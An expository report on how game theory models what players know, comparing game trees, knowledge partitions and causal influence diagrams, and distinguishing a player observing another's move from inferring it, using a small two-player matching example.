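# Knowing, observing and inferring in game models

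## What does it mean for a player to know something in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one person's choices. A game can be a card game, an auction, a job application or an arms negotiation. The model of a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff at every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome.

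The model also has to include what each player knows when choosing. A bidder who has seen the rival bids is in a different game from a bidder with a sealed envelope, even if the goods and the money are the same. Game theorists record this knowledge in two main ways. They can draw the game as a tree and mark the positions that a player cannot tell apart, or they can list all the ways the game might be going and group together those that a player cannot rule out. The choice of method usually makes no difference. But a player can learn something either by observing it or by working it out from other facts, and in some very small games the two methods then give different answers about whether the player knows it.

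### Game trees

A game tree starts from a single point and branches at every move until it reaches the possible endings. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm then learns whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The tree first branches on the worker's temperament, which is set by chance and is hard-working with probability *p*. The worker can then be at either of two positions, and the firm at any of four. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

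The worker's temperament is a state, meaning a fact that chance or nature fixes and no player chooses. Going to university is an action, because a player chooses it. Knowing what somebody wants can help predict their actions, but not the result of a coin toss, which is a state.

The firm has four positions in the tree but cannot tell some of them apart. It cannot distinguish a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so those two positions form one information set, and the two positions without a degree form another. In drawings, a dotted line usually joins the positions in a set. Each of a player's positions belongs to exactly one information set. The same actions must be available at every position in a set, because otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell positions apart.

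### Strategies and equilibrium

*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* defines a strategy as a function from a player's information sets to actions, with or without randomising. The firm chooses one action for graduates and one for non-graduates, so without randomising it has four strategies: hire everyone, hire no one, hire only graduates, or hire only non-graduates. Hiring the hard-working graduates and rejecting the lazy ones is not a strategy, because the firm would have to act differently at two positions it cannot tell apart.

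A player's strategy specifies what she would do at every information set where she might have to move, including those that the strategy itself makes unreachable. If she plans to leave a negotiation at the first offer, her strategy still includes a reply to the third offer. That reply can matter because the other side's behaviour may depend on what she would do if she stayed.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The worker gets 5 and could only lose by going to university. The firm expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 from hiring everyone and −0.5 from rejecting everyone. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose instead that only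 hard workers go to university and the firm hires only graduates. This is not an equilibrium, because a lazy worker, who gets 0 by not going, could get 5 − 2 = 3 by going. A deviation is any action other than the one a player's equilibrium strategy prescribes.

The equilibrium test barely restricts plans for positions that nobody reaches, since a bad plan there does not lower the player's payoff. To address this, Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfect equilibrium, which also requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the tree that is itself a game. When players see every move, one can usually find such an equilibrium by backward induction, which means working out the best choices at the last moves, taking those as given, and repeating the process for earlier moves back to the start.

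### Perfect and complete information

A game has perfect information when each player, at each move, knows all the earlier moves. Every information set then holds a single position. Chess has perfect information, but poker does not because players hide their cards. A game has complete information when the players know who is playing, what they can do, and what payoffs everyone has. Poker normally counts as a game of complete information because all the players know the rules and that everyone else wants to win money.

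When game theorists call two moves simultaneous, they are making an assumption about what the players know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains. One player may move an hour before the other, but if the later player has no information about the earlier move, the analysis is the same as if they had moved together.

In a set of papers from 1967–68, John Harsanyi showed how to treat ignorance about payoffs as ignorance about a chance move. Chance draws the payoffs at the start, and each player learns only part of the result. In the job market model, for example, the firm does not know how much a degree costs a particular worker, and the tree represents this as a chance move that the firm does not see.

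### Knowledge as a partition

Robert Aumann brought the other method into economics in 1976. It starts from a list of situations, each a complete description of how things might be, including what every player does and knows. Many authors call these "states" or "possible worlds", but this report uses "situation" to avoid confusion with states such as the worker's temperament. An event is a set of situations. For example, the event "Ann goes up" is the set of all situations in which Ann goes up.

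For each player, a partition then divides the situations into cells, so that each situation lies in exactly one cell. A cell contains the situations that the player cannot tell apart. Write Πᵢ(w) for player i's cell at situation w. The player knows event E at w when every situation in that cell lies in E:

Kᵢ(E) = { w : Πᵢ(w) ⊆ E }

Suppose that in a game Ann has chosen up or down and Bob has chosen left or right, but neither has revealed their choice. There are four possible situations. If the actual one is up-left, Ann's cell, the set of situations she considers possible, is {up-left, up-right}. She has gone up in both, so she knows that she has gone up. Bob's cell is {up-left, down-left}. Ann has gone down in one of these, so he does not know her choice. He does know that Ann knows her own choice, because she knows it in both.

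Two situations can contain the same actions but differ in what the players know. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* gives an example in which the players follow the same strategies in two situations, but player 2 knows player 1's strategy in only one of them. A list of outcomes alone could not represent that difference.

Several properties follow from the definition:

- **What a player knows is true.** The actual situation always lies in the player's own cell, so anything that holds throughout the cell holds in fact.
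- **Players know what they know.** The cell is the same at every situation inside it, so a player who knows E at one of them knows E at all of them.
- **Players know what they do not know**, for the same reason.
- **Players know whatever follows from what they know.** If E lies inside F, a cell that fits inside E also fits inside F.

The last property is a strong idealisation. A player in this model who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them. Real people are not like this, but the assumption lets a theorist follow an inference to its end without modelling the effort of thinking.

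Knowledge in this sense is stronger than being completely sure. Game theorists usually model beliefs by giving each player probabilities over the situations in the current cell, and they say that a player fully believes an event when its probability is 1. But a player can give probability 0 to a situation in the cell. In a model from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Bob's cells contains two situations, one where Ann has gone up and one where she has gone down, and Bob gives probability 1 to the second. He is therefore sure in both situations that she has gone down. He is wrong if she has gone up, and even if she has gone down he does not know it, because his information does not rule out that she went up.

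Players can also know what other players know. An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists often assume that the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, though many arguments need only one or two levels of this knowledge.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A cell lists the situations that a player cannot exclude and leaves out why the others are excluded. Halpern complains that neither trees nor partitions make clear where a player's knowledge comes from. Causal graphs supply some of what is missing. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow marks a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows running into it. Multiplying the right entries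 gives the probability of any complete outcome:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Hammond and colleagues write this as do(Y = y), a notation they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operation deletes every arrow into Y, fixes Y's value at y, and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. This is different from learning that Y equals y. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, and that 80% of the hard-working and 20% of the lazy get a degree. Someone who learns that a worker has a degree should think it 80% likely that the worker is hard-working. If a charity gives everybody a degree, the arrow from temperament to degree is deleted, and the probability is 50% again.

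In a causal graph of a game, the players' decisions are also variables. A decision has no table until its player supplies one. An arrow into a decision is called an information link, and it means that the decision can depend directly on the variable the arrow comes from.

### The matching example

A game with two players and two actions is enough to pull the two accounts of knowledge apart. Player 1 chooses Left or Right, and then player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1 gets 2 for Left and 1 for Right, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 1's choice and 0 otherwise. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

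| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Left** | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Right** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the open version, player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. She has two information sets with one position in each, and therefore four strategies (leaving out randomising): always Left, always Right, copy player 1, or do the opposite. In the hidden version, she does not see the move, so her two positions form a single information set and she has only two strategies, Left and Right. Both versions have complete information, but only the open version has perfect information.

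The hidden version has one equilibrium, in which both players choose Left. In the open version, Left with "copy" is an equilibrium, and so is Left with "always Left", because player 2 never has to respond to Right. Only the equilibrium with "copy" is subgame perfect. In every equilibrium of either version, both players end up choosing Left, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

Suppose that player 2 knows the payoffs and knows that player 1 is rational, in the sense that he never chooses an action when another would serve him better. Left strictly dominates Right for player 1, which means that it gives him a higher payoff whatever player 2 does, so no belief about player 2 would make Right his best choice. He therefore plays Left in every situation in which he is rational. Since player 2 knows that he is rational, her whole cell lies inside the event "player 1 is rational", which lies inside the event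 "player 1 plays Left". By the definition of knowledge, she knows that he plays Left. The argument doesn't depend on her seeing his move, so it holds in both the hidden and open versions.

The argument does not require player 1 to know anything about player 2, nor does it require his rationality to be common knowledge. It also avoids a well-known exception to reasoning from dominance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cooperating may still be rational for a player who believes that the other's choice will mirror her own. Such a belief makes no difference to player 1 in the matching example, because his payoff does not depend on player 2's action.

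The argument depends on player 2 *knowing* that player 1 is rational. If she only believes it with probability 1, she is just as certain of Left but could be mistaken.

### Does player 2 know?

In the hidden version, the partition implies that player 2 knows player 1 has played Left, but the tree implies that she does not. Her information set in the tree contains a position that follows Left and one that follows Right, and an information set is supposed to group the positions that a player cannot tell apart.

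*From rules to runs* (Li and Wang, 2015) discusses a game with nearly the same structure, in which player 2 has two positions in one information set but is sure she is at the left one because she knows what a rational player 1 prefers. The paper attributes this conflict to the use of information sets for two purposes. Game theorists mostly treat the sets as part of the rules, recording what information the game gives each player, but they also treat them as a description of what players are actually unsure about during play. People tend to say interchangeably that an information set means player 2 is not informed where she is, does not observe the move, or cannot distinguish the two histories. In the hidden version of the matching example, the first two are true and the last is false.

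The same difficulty can arise without an opponent. Halpern discusses a one-player game that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, as do Li and Wang. A fair coin sends the player to one of two positions, and she sees which. She can stop there or go on, and if she goes on she must choose left or right after forgetting how the coin fell. Her best plan is to stop after one result and, after the other, to go on and choose right, for an expected payoff of 3. Yet if the coin sends her to the position where she meant to stop, she seems to do better by changing her mind, going on, and choosing left, which would raise the expected payoff to 3.5. This requires her to act differently at two positions in the same information set, which no strategy allows. Halpern argues that she can do it if she remembers changing her plan, because she can then work out how the coin fell from the plan she is now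 following.

Halpern's remedy is to write down everything a player has in mind at each moment, which he calls her local state. She knows a fact if it holds at every moment when her local state would be the same. In the hidden version, player 2 does not know that player 1 played Left if her local state contains only what she has seen, but she may know it if her local state also contains information about his strategy. The modeler therefore has to decide what each local state contains, which is an improvement on drawing dotted lines. But once player 1's strategy is in player 2's local state, the definition does not distinguish a move she inferred from one she saw.

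Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, find a related gap. A partition records the stock of information that a player has at some point, and they want to model the flow of messages that reach the player during the game. In one of their examples, chess players on a website can read all the past moves from a log, while two friends at a kitchen table have to remember them. If everyone has a perfect memory, both ways of playing lead to the same partitions, although the information arrived differently. They propose describing the rules separately from what the players bring to the game, such as memory. Player 2's inference about Left would naturally belong with what the players bring, since no message from the game contains it.

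In the hidden version, player 2 is as certain of Left as she would be if she had watched player 1 move, and she makes the same choice for the same payoff. But however certain she is, "copy player 1" is a strategy only in the open version. In the hidden version, she knows player 1's move because of the partition, but the tree does not let her choice depend on that move.

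## When does a player observe something, in causal terms?

In the open version of the matching example, player 1's move affects player 2 before she chooses. For example, she sees his card on the table or hears a referee read it out. In the hidden version, his move has no such effect on her, and she works it out from his payoffs. A causal graph can record this difference with a single arrow.

### Games as graphs

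*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) explains graphs of this kind with a story about two neighbours. Alice may build a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree, which might make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay a tree doctor to improve its chances of surviving the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a tree doctor has come but unable to observe the tree's health.

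A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has three kinds of variable. Chance variables are things no player chooses, such as whether the tree gets sick. Decision variables are the players' choices, such as whether to call the doctor. Utility variables are payoffs, and a player with several adds them up. No arrow leads out of a utility variable.

The table that a player supplies for a decision is called a *decision rule*. It gives the odds of each action for every combination of values that the decision's parents can take:

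π_D(d | pa_D) = probability of action d when the parents of D have the values pa_D

Bob's decision has one parent, the tree's health. His decision rule therefore has two entries, one for a sick tree and one for a healthy-looking tree. It has no entry for a poisoned tree, so he cannot plan to call the doctor only if Alice is to blame. A player's strategy consists of one decision rule for each of their decisions.

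Once the players have chosen their rules, every variable has a probability table. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of each complete outcome, as in a causal graph without players. Expected payoffs follow from these probabilities.

Koller and Milch also show how to turn a MAID into a game tree. The tree branches on the variables in order, and two positions for the same decision go into one information set exactly when the decision's parents have the same values at both. The tree and the graph then give the same expected payoffs for corresponding strategies, but the graph can be far smaller. In one of their examples, a new road reaches a row of landowners one after another, and each decides what to build after seeing only the two nearest plots to the north. With 20 owners, two kinds of land and two possible buildings, the graph needs 20 chance variables and 20 decisions, besides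 the payoffs, while the tree has 2⁴⁰ endings, about a trillion.

Koller and Milch describe a decision's parents as the variables whose values the player "knows" when choosing. "Observes" would be more accurate, because in the hidden version of the matching example, player 2 knows that player 1 has gone Left even though his move is not a parent of her decision.

Arrows in a MAID need not be causal unless they involve decisions. An arrow from a barometer to a storm can give the right probabilities, even though moving the needle would not cause a storm. Hammond and colleagues therefore define a *causal game* as a MAID that also correctly predicts the effects of interventions, whatever decision rules the players adopt.

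### The matching example as two graphs

The matching example has no chance variables. Write D1 and D2 for the two players' decisions and U1 and U2 for their payoffs:

```
   Open version                 Hidden version

U1 <--- D1 ---> D2            U1 <--- D1      D2
          \    /                        \    /
           v  v                          v  v
            U2                            U2
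```

The graphs differ only in the information link from D1 to D2. In the open version, player 2's decision rule has one entry for Left and one for Right, while in the hidden version it has a single entry. Both graphs have an arrow from D1 to U2 because her payoff depends on his move whether or not she sees it, but that arrow doesn't let her base her choice on his move.

Player 1 moves first in both versions, so the missing link does not reflect a difference in timing. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a country that threatens to retaliate if attacked but may be bluffing. The paper uses the same dependency diagram whether or not the attacker can tell that the threat is a bluff. If arrows into decisions are information links, these two games need different graphs.

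A link can also be missing because a rule forbids the player to use the information. Hammond and colleagues model the British home insurance market, in which two insurers quote a price to a customer who already has a policy with one of them. A regulator proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. In the graph, the ban removes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the two pricing decisions. The insurers still have this information, but their prices can no longer depend on it. In the model, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. After it, one insurer charges everybody £288 and the other £250, and the average customer is £28.88 worse off. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows that "observe" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because a player observes only what the decision can respond to.

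### A test by intervention

We can test whether a variable reaches a decision by holding every player's decision rule fixed, setting the variable from outside to one value and then another, and comparing the values that the decision's parents take. This relies on a distinction drawn by Hammond and colleagues, although they do not present the procedure as a test of observation. They call an intervention *post-policy* if it happens after the players have settled on their strategies, so that nobody can adapt to it, and *pre-policy* if the players learn of it before then.

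Suppose somebody forces player 1 to play Right in the open version. Player 2 now sees Right where she would have seen Left, so his move passes the test. In the hidden version, forcing him to play Right doesn't change what she sees, so she still plays Left and gets 0.

Player 2 must not know about the push in advance, although other people may. If somebody told her about it, she would play Right in the hidden version too, but she would be responding to the announcement. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to interventions that some players can see and others cannot.

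Player 2's action alone is not enough to tell whether she observed the push. If her strategy in the open version is "always Left", she plays Left after the push even though she watched it happen. The test therefore has to compare the information that reaches her, or ask whether *any* decision rule would make her action respond. "Copy player 1" is such a rule in the open version, but the hidden version has none.

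The test also counts some variables that the player does not observe. If somebody forces Alice to poison the tree, the tree is more likely to get sick, which changes what Bob sees, but he does not observe the poisoning. A stricter test holds every other variable fixed, including the tree's health. Poisoning the tree then no longer changes what Bob sees, but a change in the tree's health still does. This test picks out exactly the parents of the decision. In a finished model it only restates the definition, but it helps a modeller who is still deciding which arrows to draw.

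### Observable and latent variables

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) build a definition on the same idea in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including about things its developers cannot check. For any given decision, they call its parents *observable* and all other variables *latent*. A variable can therefore be observable for one player but not another, or become observable only for a later decision.

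A historical example is the planet Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Under the definition, Neptune was latent for every astronomer until then, and the telescope added a parent to Galle's decision. A player can infer the value of a latent variable almost correctly, as the astronomers did with Neptune's position.

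Neptune passes the generous version of the intervention test, because if something had shifted the planet before 1846, the orbit of Uranus would have changed, and eventually so would the astronomers' records. It fails the strict version because the astronomers inferred it from its effects. Player 1's hidden move fails both versions, because Player 2 infers it from his payoffs and rationality, which led to it, and no effect of the move reaches her.

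A player can observe something without understanding it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. Both the drone's AI and the operator observe the scanner's output, but to the operator it is a meaningless cloud of points. The AI may be much better at guessing the shapes of nearby objects, which are latent for both. An information link makes a value available to a player, and the theory assumes that the player makes full use of it.

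### Instruments

Friedl and colleagues also describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Its wind reading comes from an anemometer that jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The natural graph has an arrow from the wind to the reading and another from the reading to the AI's decision. Changes in the wind affect the reading only until the anemometer jams. Strictly speaking, the AI observes the reading throughout and never observes the wind. If it learns about the jam, it should ignore the reading and rely on the other measurements, or on how windy the place usually is.

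A telescope is also an instrument, and strictly speaking Galle observed an image in an eyepiece, but Friedl and colleagues treat the planet itself as the new parent. This shortcut is harmless unless someone uses the model to ask what would happen if the telescope showed something false. With the anemometer, the question is what would happen if the reading were false, so the reading needs its own variable. What counts as observed therefore depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the chain from the world to the player. A sensible rule is to use separate variables for an instrument's reading and what it measures whenever an intervention under discussion could make the two differ.

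### Noisy and divided observation

The same treatment works when observations are noisy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each player a probability distribution over possible observations, which depends on the state and can also depend on the players' actions. In a graph, the observation is a chance variable between the state and the decision.

Take a state that is either good or bad, and a signal that is right 90% of the time. The player observes the signal and infers the state, with less than certainty. If good and bad were equally likely to begin with, a "bad" signal makes it 90% likely that the state is bad. If the state was good with probability 99%, the same signal leaves it good with probability

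(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 92%

The signal passes the generous test because changing the state from good to bad raises the chance of a "bad" signal from 10% to 90%. A signal that was right only half the time would fail. The graph would still contain the arrow, because an arrow permits influence but doesn't require it.

In a game tree, both states stay in the same information set as long as the signal can be wrong, whether the error rate is 10% or one in a million. They separate only when the error rate is exactly zero.

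Observation can also be divided between players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls a game *jointly fully observable* when all the players' observations together determine the state, even if no single player's do. If Ann sees one of two face-down cards and Bob sees the other, together they could name both cards, but neither could alone. In the graph, each card has an arrow only to the decision of the player who sees it.

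### Observation that happens only sometimes

Suppose a curtain hangs between the two players in the matching example, and chance determines whether it is open. Player 2 sees player 1's move only if the curtain is open. There should therefore be a direct information link from his move to her decision when the curtain is open, but not when it is closed.

The solution is to add a variable for what she sees, with the values "Left", "Right" and "curtain". Its parents are player 1's move and the position of the curtain, and it is the only parent of her decision. Her decision rule then has three entries, so she has 2³ = 8 deterministic strategies. If the modeller instead drew arrows directly from the move and the curtain to her decision, the rule would have four entries and she would have 16 deterministic strategies. In some of these, she would copy player 1's move even when the curtain is closed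 and she can't see it.

The curtain's position can be a decision rather than a chance event, for example if a player can pay to open it. If player 1 controls the curtain, closing it may reveal his move. If he closes it only when he plays Right, player 2 observes that the curtain is closed and infers that he played Right.

A tree represents this case more naturally, because the modeller can join the positions where the curtain is closed and leave the others separate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that graphs are a less natural choice when one variable depends on another only in some circumstances. They add that graphs can obscure the structure of a game that ends immediately on one path but continues for several moves on another. Koller and Milch note that a naive MAID of a lopsided tree can be exponentially larger than the tree.

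### Putting observations into the game

Other researchers have added observations to trees directly. *Problems with the EFG formalism* (Kovarik and Lisy, 2019) starts from a tree without information sets and attaches to each position the observation that each player receives there. (EFG stands for "extensive-form game", the technical name for a game tree.) A player with a perfect memory keeps a record of these observations and of her own actions, and two positions belong to the same information set when they produce the same record.

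The reason for the change is that ordinary information sets describe what a player has learned by the time she moves, but not when she learned it. In one of their examples, a referee turns up a card, player 1 has one second to bet or give up, and then player 2 has one second to do the same. The usual tree is the same whether player 2 sees the card when the referee turns it up, which gives her two seconds to think, or the rules make her keep her eyes closed until her turn, which gives her only one.

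Kovarik and Lisy also say that a player can *deduce* a fact from her observations when it holds at every position compatible with her record. A chess player who knows where the pieces stand and hears "C4 to E4" can deduce that the queen has taken a rook. This inference relies only on the rules. In the hidden version of the matching example, player 2's record is the same after Left and after Right, so she cannot deduce the move in this sense. To infer that player 1 chose Left, she also needs to know his payoffs and that he is rational.

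By the end of the paper, Kovarik and Lisy recommend giving up trees as the basic model. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, propose *factored-observation stochastic games*, in which the players' actions change the state of the world and each player receives a private observation and a public one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) illustrates this with poker, where a player's own cards are private observations, and the cards on the table and the bets are public. Writing out every possible course of play turns such a game into a tree. Kovařík and colleagues show that any tree can be produced this way from some such game, provided that players have perfect recall and the moves can be placed on a common timeline.

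### When the two descriptions come apart

We can describe a player's information by what she observes at each step or by which histories she cannot tell apart. *Observation and Distinction* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2018) compares these descriptions for games that never end, with players who never forget and always know how many rounds have passed. In general the two are equivalent. If we know what the player observes, we group the histories that produce the same sequence of observations. If we start from the groups instead, we can let her observe, at each step, the name of the group that contains the current history.

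The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when both have to come from machines with finite memory. A machine that produces observations has a fixed set of symbols, which limits how much information the player can receive in one round, while a machine that decides whether the player can distinguish two histories has no such limit.

Suppose an opponent secretly chooses between two actions in every round, until somebody opens a log that reveals all the past choices. The log must distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, so no fixed set of symbols is large enough for every number of rounds. A machine that compares two histories only has to keep track of whether they have differed so far and whether the log is open. It groups them together if they are identical or if the log is still closed in both.

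Berwanger and Doyen prove that descriptions by comparison are strictly more expressive in this setting. They also give a procedure that decides whether such a description has an equivalent in observations and, if it does, constructs the observing machine. The result matters for software that must represent endless games in finite form, but not for a game as small as the matching example.

The general equivalence creates a problem for a theory of observation, because any partition can be rewritten as a list of observations, even one that is fine-grained only because the player is good at inference. If player 2's cell in the hidden version contains only situations in which player 1 goes Left, the recipe gives her an "observation" that occurs only when he goes Left. But she receives no such signal in the game, and forcing him to go Right would not change what reaches her. To rule out this sort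 of observation, the modeller needs to know what causes what, as well as how the partition groups situations.

### Recovering the links from behaviour

An outsider who does not know the rules of a game might try to work out who observes whom from what the players do. Penalva and Ryall (2008), in *Empirical Implications of Information Structure in Finite Extensive Form Games*, study how far this is possible using only the frequencies of the players' actions, with no assumptions about payoffs or equilibrium. An earlier version, *Causal assessment in finite extensive-form games*, calls two games *empirically equivalent* when any pattern of frequencies that strategies can produce in either game can also be produced by strategies in the other. An outsider cannot tell such games apart, however much data on actions they have.

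Their central idea is to look at which actions are statistically independent of one another. In the hidden version of the matching example, the two moves must be independent if each player randomises separately. If each player goes Left half the time, each of the four combinations should occur 25% of the time. Suppose an outsider instead finds both players going Left in 40% of plays, both going Right in 40%, and each of the two mismatches in 10%. The hidden version cannot produce this pattern, but the open version can if player 2 copies player 1's move 80% of the time.

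The reverse inference does not work, because a player who can see a move may ignore it. The open version can therefore produce every pattern that the hidden one can. Assuming equilibrium would not help here, because both players always go Left in every equilibrium of either version. A correlation can also mislead when the data omit a common cause. For example, two drivers who never see each other may stop and go together because they are watching the same traffic light.

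With three players, we can learn more from independence. If player 3 sees only player 2's action, and player 2 sees only player 1's, then the actions of players 1 and 3 are independent given player 2's action. If player 3 sees the actions of both players 1 and 2, who do not see each other's, then players 1 and 2 act independently, but their actions can be correlated given player 3's action.

With two players, however, even a strong correlation leaves the direction of the link open. The 40–10–10–40 pattern also fits a game in which player 2 moves first, choosing Left half the time, and player 1 sees her move and copies it 80% of the time. Any pattern of two actions can be split up either way, since

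Pr(d₁) × Pr(d₂ | d₁) = Pr(d₂) × Pr(d₁ | d₂)

Knowing who moved first would show which player sees the other's move, and so would an intervention. If somebody forces player 1 to play Right without warning, player 2 plays Right 80% of the time if she sees his move, but only half the time if he sees hers.

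## How can a player know another's action without observing it?

In the hidden version of the matching example, player 2 is certain that player 1 goes Left, although there is no information link from his move to her decision. A causal graph can show why she is certain, and therefore whether she would still believe he went Left if he did something else.

### A definition of inferred knowledge

Let A be another player's action, D the decision of the player who wants to know it, and π the strategies that everybody is following. Write Pr^π for the probabilities that the graph gives under those strategies. Suppose that D's parents have the values pa_D, and that these values have a probability above zero. The player at D infers that A = a if

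- A is not a parent of D, and
- Pr^π(A = a | pa_D) = 1.

In the hidden version, player 2's decision has no parents, so the condition on probabilities is just Pr^π(D1 = Left) = 1, which holds if player 1's strategy is Left. If his strategy were to go Left nine times out of ten, player 2 would be 90% sure of Left and would not have inferred it in this sense.

A player who observes A is certain of it whatever strategies the players follow. To infer A, she usually also has to know the strategies, or know enough about the other players to work them out. Her inference will be right as long as everybody follows π, but the definition does not specify what she would think if somebody did not.

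### Effects, causes and pure reasoning

The evidence for an action can come from its effects or from its causes. Sometimes the play provides no evidence at all, and the player reasons only from the payoffs and the other player's rationality. These sources respond differently to a deviation. To test one of them, hold all the decision rules fixed, force the other player to take a different action, and ask whether the player at D would become certain of the new action. This is more demanding than the intervention test for observation, which asked only whether anything that reaches her would change. There must be a rule g for reading the action off what she sees, such that

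g(pa_D) = a′ whenever somebody sets A to a′, for every action a′.

Suppose player 1 walks left or right across fresh snow, and player 2 sees only his footprints. The graph has an arrow from his move to the footprints and another from the footprints to her decision. If each direction always leaves its own tracks, the footprints are a faithful effect of the move, and her knowledge passes the test. In equilibrium he always goes left, so tracks on the right have probability zero, and the conditional probability of his move given those tracks is undefined. If she saw them, she would still know he went right, because only a walk to the right can leave tracks there, whatever his strategy.

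A firm can work out a rival's output from the market price in the same way. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output. If a firm makes 30 units and sees a price of 40, its rival must have made 30 units. If the rival had made 40, the price would have been 30, and the firm would have worked out 40. If demand also varies by chance, the firm can no longer be certain of the rival's output.

An effect can make a player certain of another's action without being faithful. Suppose player 1 has a third option, Middle, and a bell rings after Left or Middle but not after Right. His strategy is to toss a coin to choose between Left and Right. When the bell rings, player 2 rules out Right because of the bell and Middle because his strategy never uses it, so she is certain that he chose Left. If he deviates to Middle, the bell still rings, and she is just as certain but wrong.

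Now suppose that player 1 writes his plan on a card before he moves, and player 2 reads the card. Arrows run from the card to both decisions, but none runs from his move to her decision. If the card says Left and she knows that he follows it, she is certain that he will go Left. Forcing him to go Right deletes the arrow from the card to his move but doesn't change the card, so she still expects Left. A player's character, or a computer program that chooses for the player, can take the place of the card.

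When a player knows another's action from its cause, that knowledge still takes some changes into account. If player 1 changes his mind before he writes the card, the card will be different. The card fails to reflect only what happens after he writes it and before he moves.

The evidence for an action can also be another effect of the same cause. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from Aumann, in which two players may have gone to the same business school. A third player does not know what the school teaches, but thinks it likely that they will act alike. If she were certain of this, she could watch one of them and infer what the other was doing. But if the one she cannot see makes a mistake, the action she sees stays the same, and she infers the wrong action.

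In the hidden version, player 2 has only the payoffs to reason from, without footprints or a card, and the payoffs stay the same if somebody forces player 1 to go Right. Reasoning from payoffs also works in fewer games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowing other players' payoffs may not reveal their choices, because several choices may be rational or the players may randomise. If Ann and Bob want only to meet, and either of two cafés would do, Bob can't work out from Ann's payoffs which one she will pick.

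A player can sometimes infer an action before anyone could observe it. Player 1 can work out that player 2 will go Left, provided he knows that she is rational and that she knows he is rational. She has not moved yet, so he cannot have seen her action or its effects.

### When player 1 slips

Suppose that player 1 means to play Left, but his hand slips and he plays Right, and nobody announces the slip. If player 1 had played Left as he meant to, player 2 would have been correctly certain that he had, in all four cases below.

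| What player 2 relies on | What reaches her after the slip | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing his move | The move, Right | He went Right |
| His footprints | Tracks on the right | He went Right |
| His written plan | A card that reads "Left" | He went Left |
| His payoffs and rationality | Nothing | He went Left |

Player 2 can infer the other player's move from footprints as reliably as if she had seen it. She can know the move even after a deviation, provided that her evidence is an effect that shows which move was actually made. If she instead infers the move from the card or the payoffs, a deviation leaves her certain of something false, so she does not know what the other player did.

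The difference also shows up in ordinary probabilities once she allows for slips. If player 1 slips one time in a hundred, a card that reads "Left" makes her 99% sure of Left, while tracks on the left still make her completely sure.

### Runs and protocols

Halpern's remedy for the hidden version let a player's local state include the other player's strategy. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) brings the strategy in another way, using a model that suits both people and machines. In this model, a local state is just a participant's record so far. A *run* is one complete history, giving everybody's local state and the state of their surroundings at every moment. A *protocol* specifies what a participant may do in each local state, much as a strategy does. The protocols and the rules of the surroundings together determine which runs are possible.

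Write rᵢ(m) for participant i's local state at time m in run r. Participant i knows a fact at that moment if the fact holds at every time m′ in every possible run r′ for which

r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)

A player's knowledge depends on both her record and which runs the protocols allow. In the hidden version, player 2's record can be blank. If player 1's protocol is to go Left, no possible run contains Right, so she knows that he goes Left. If his protocol allows either move, she has the same record but does not know which move he makes.

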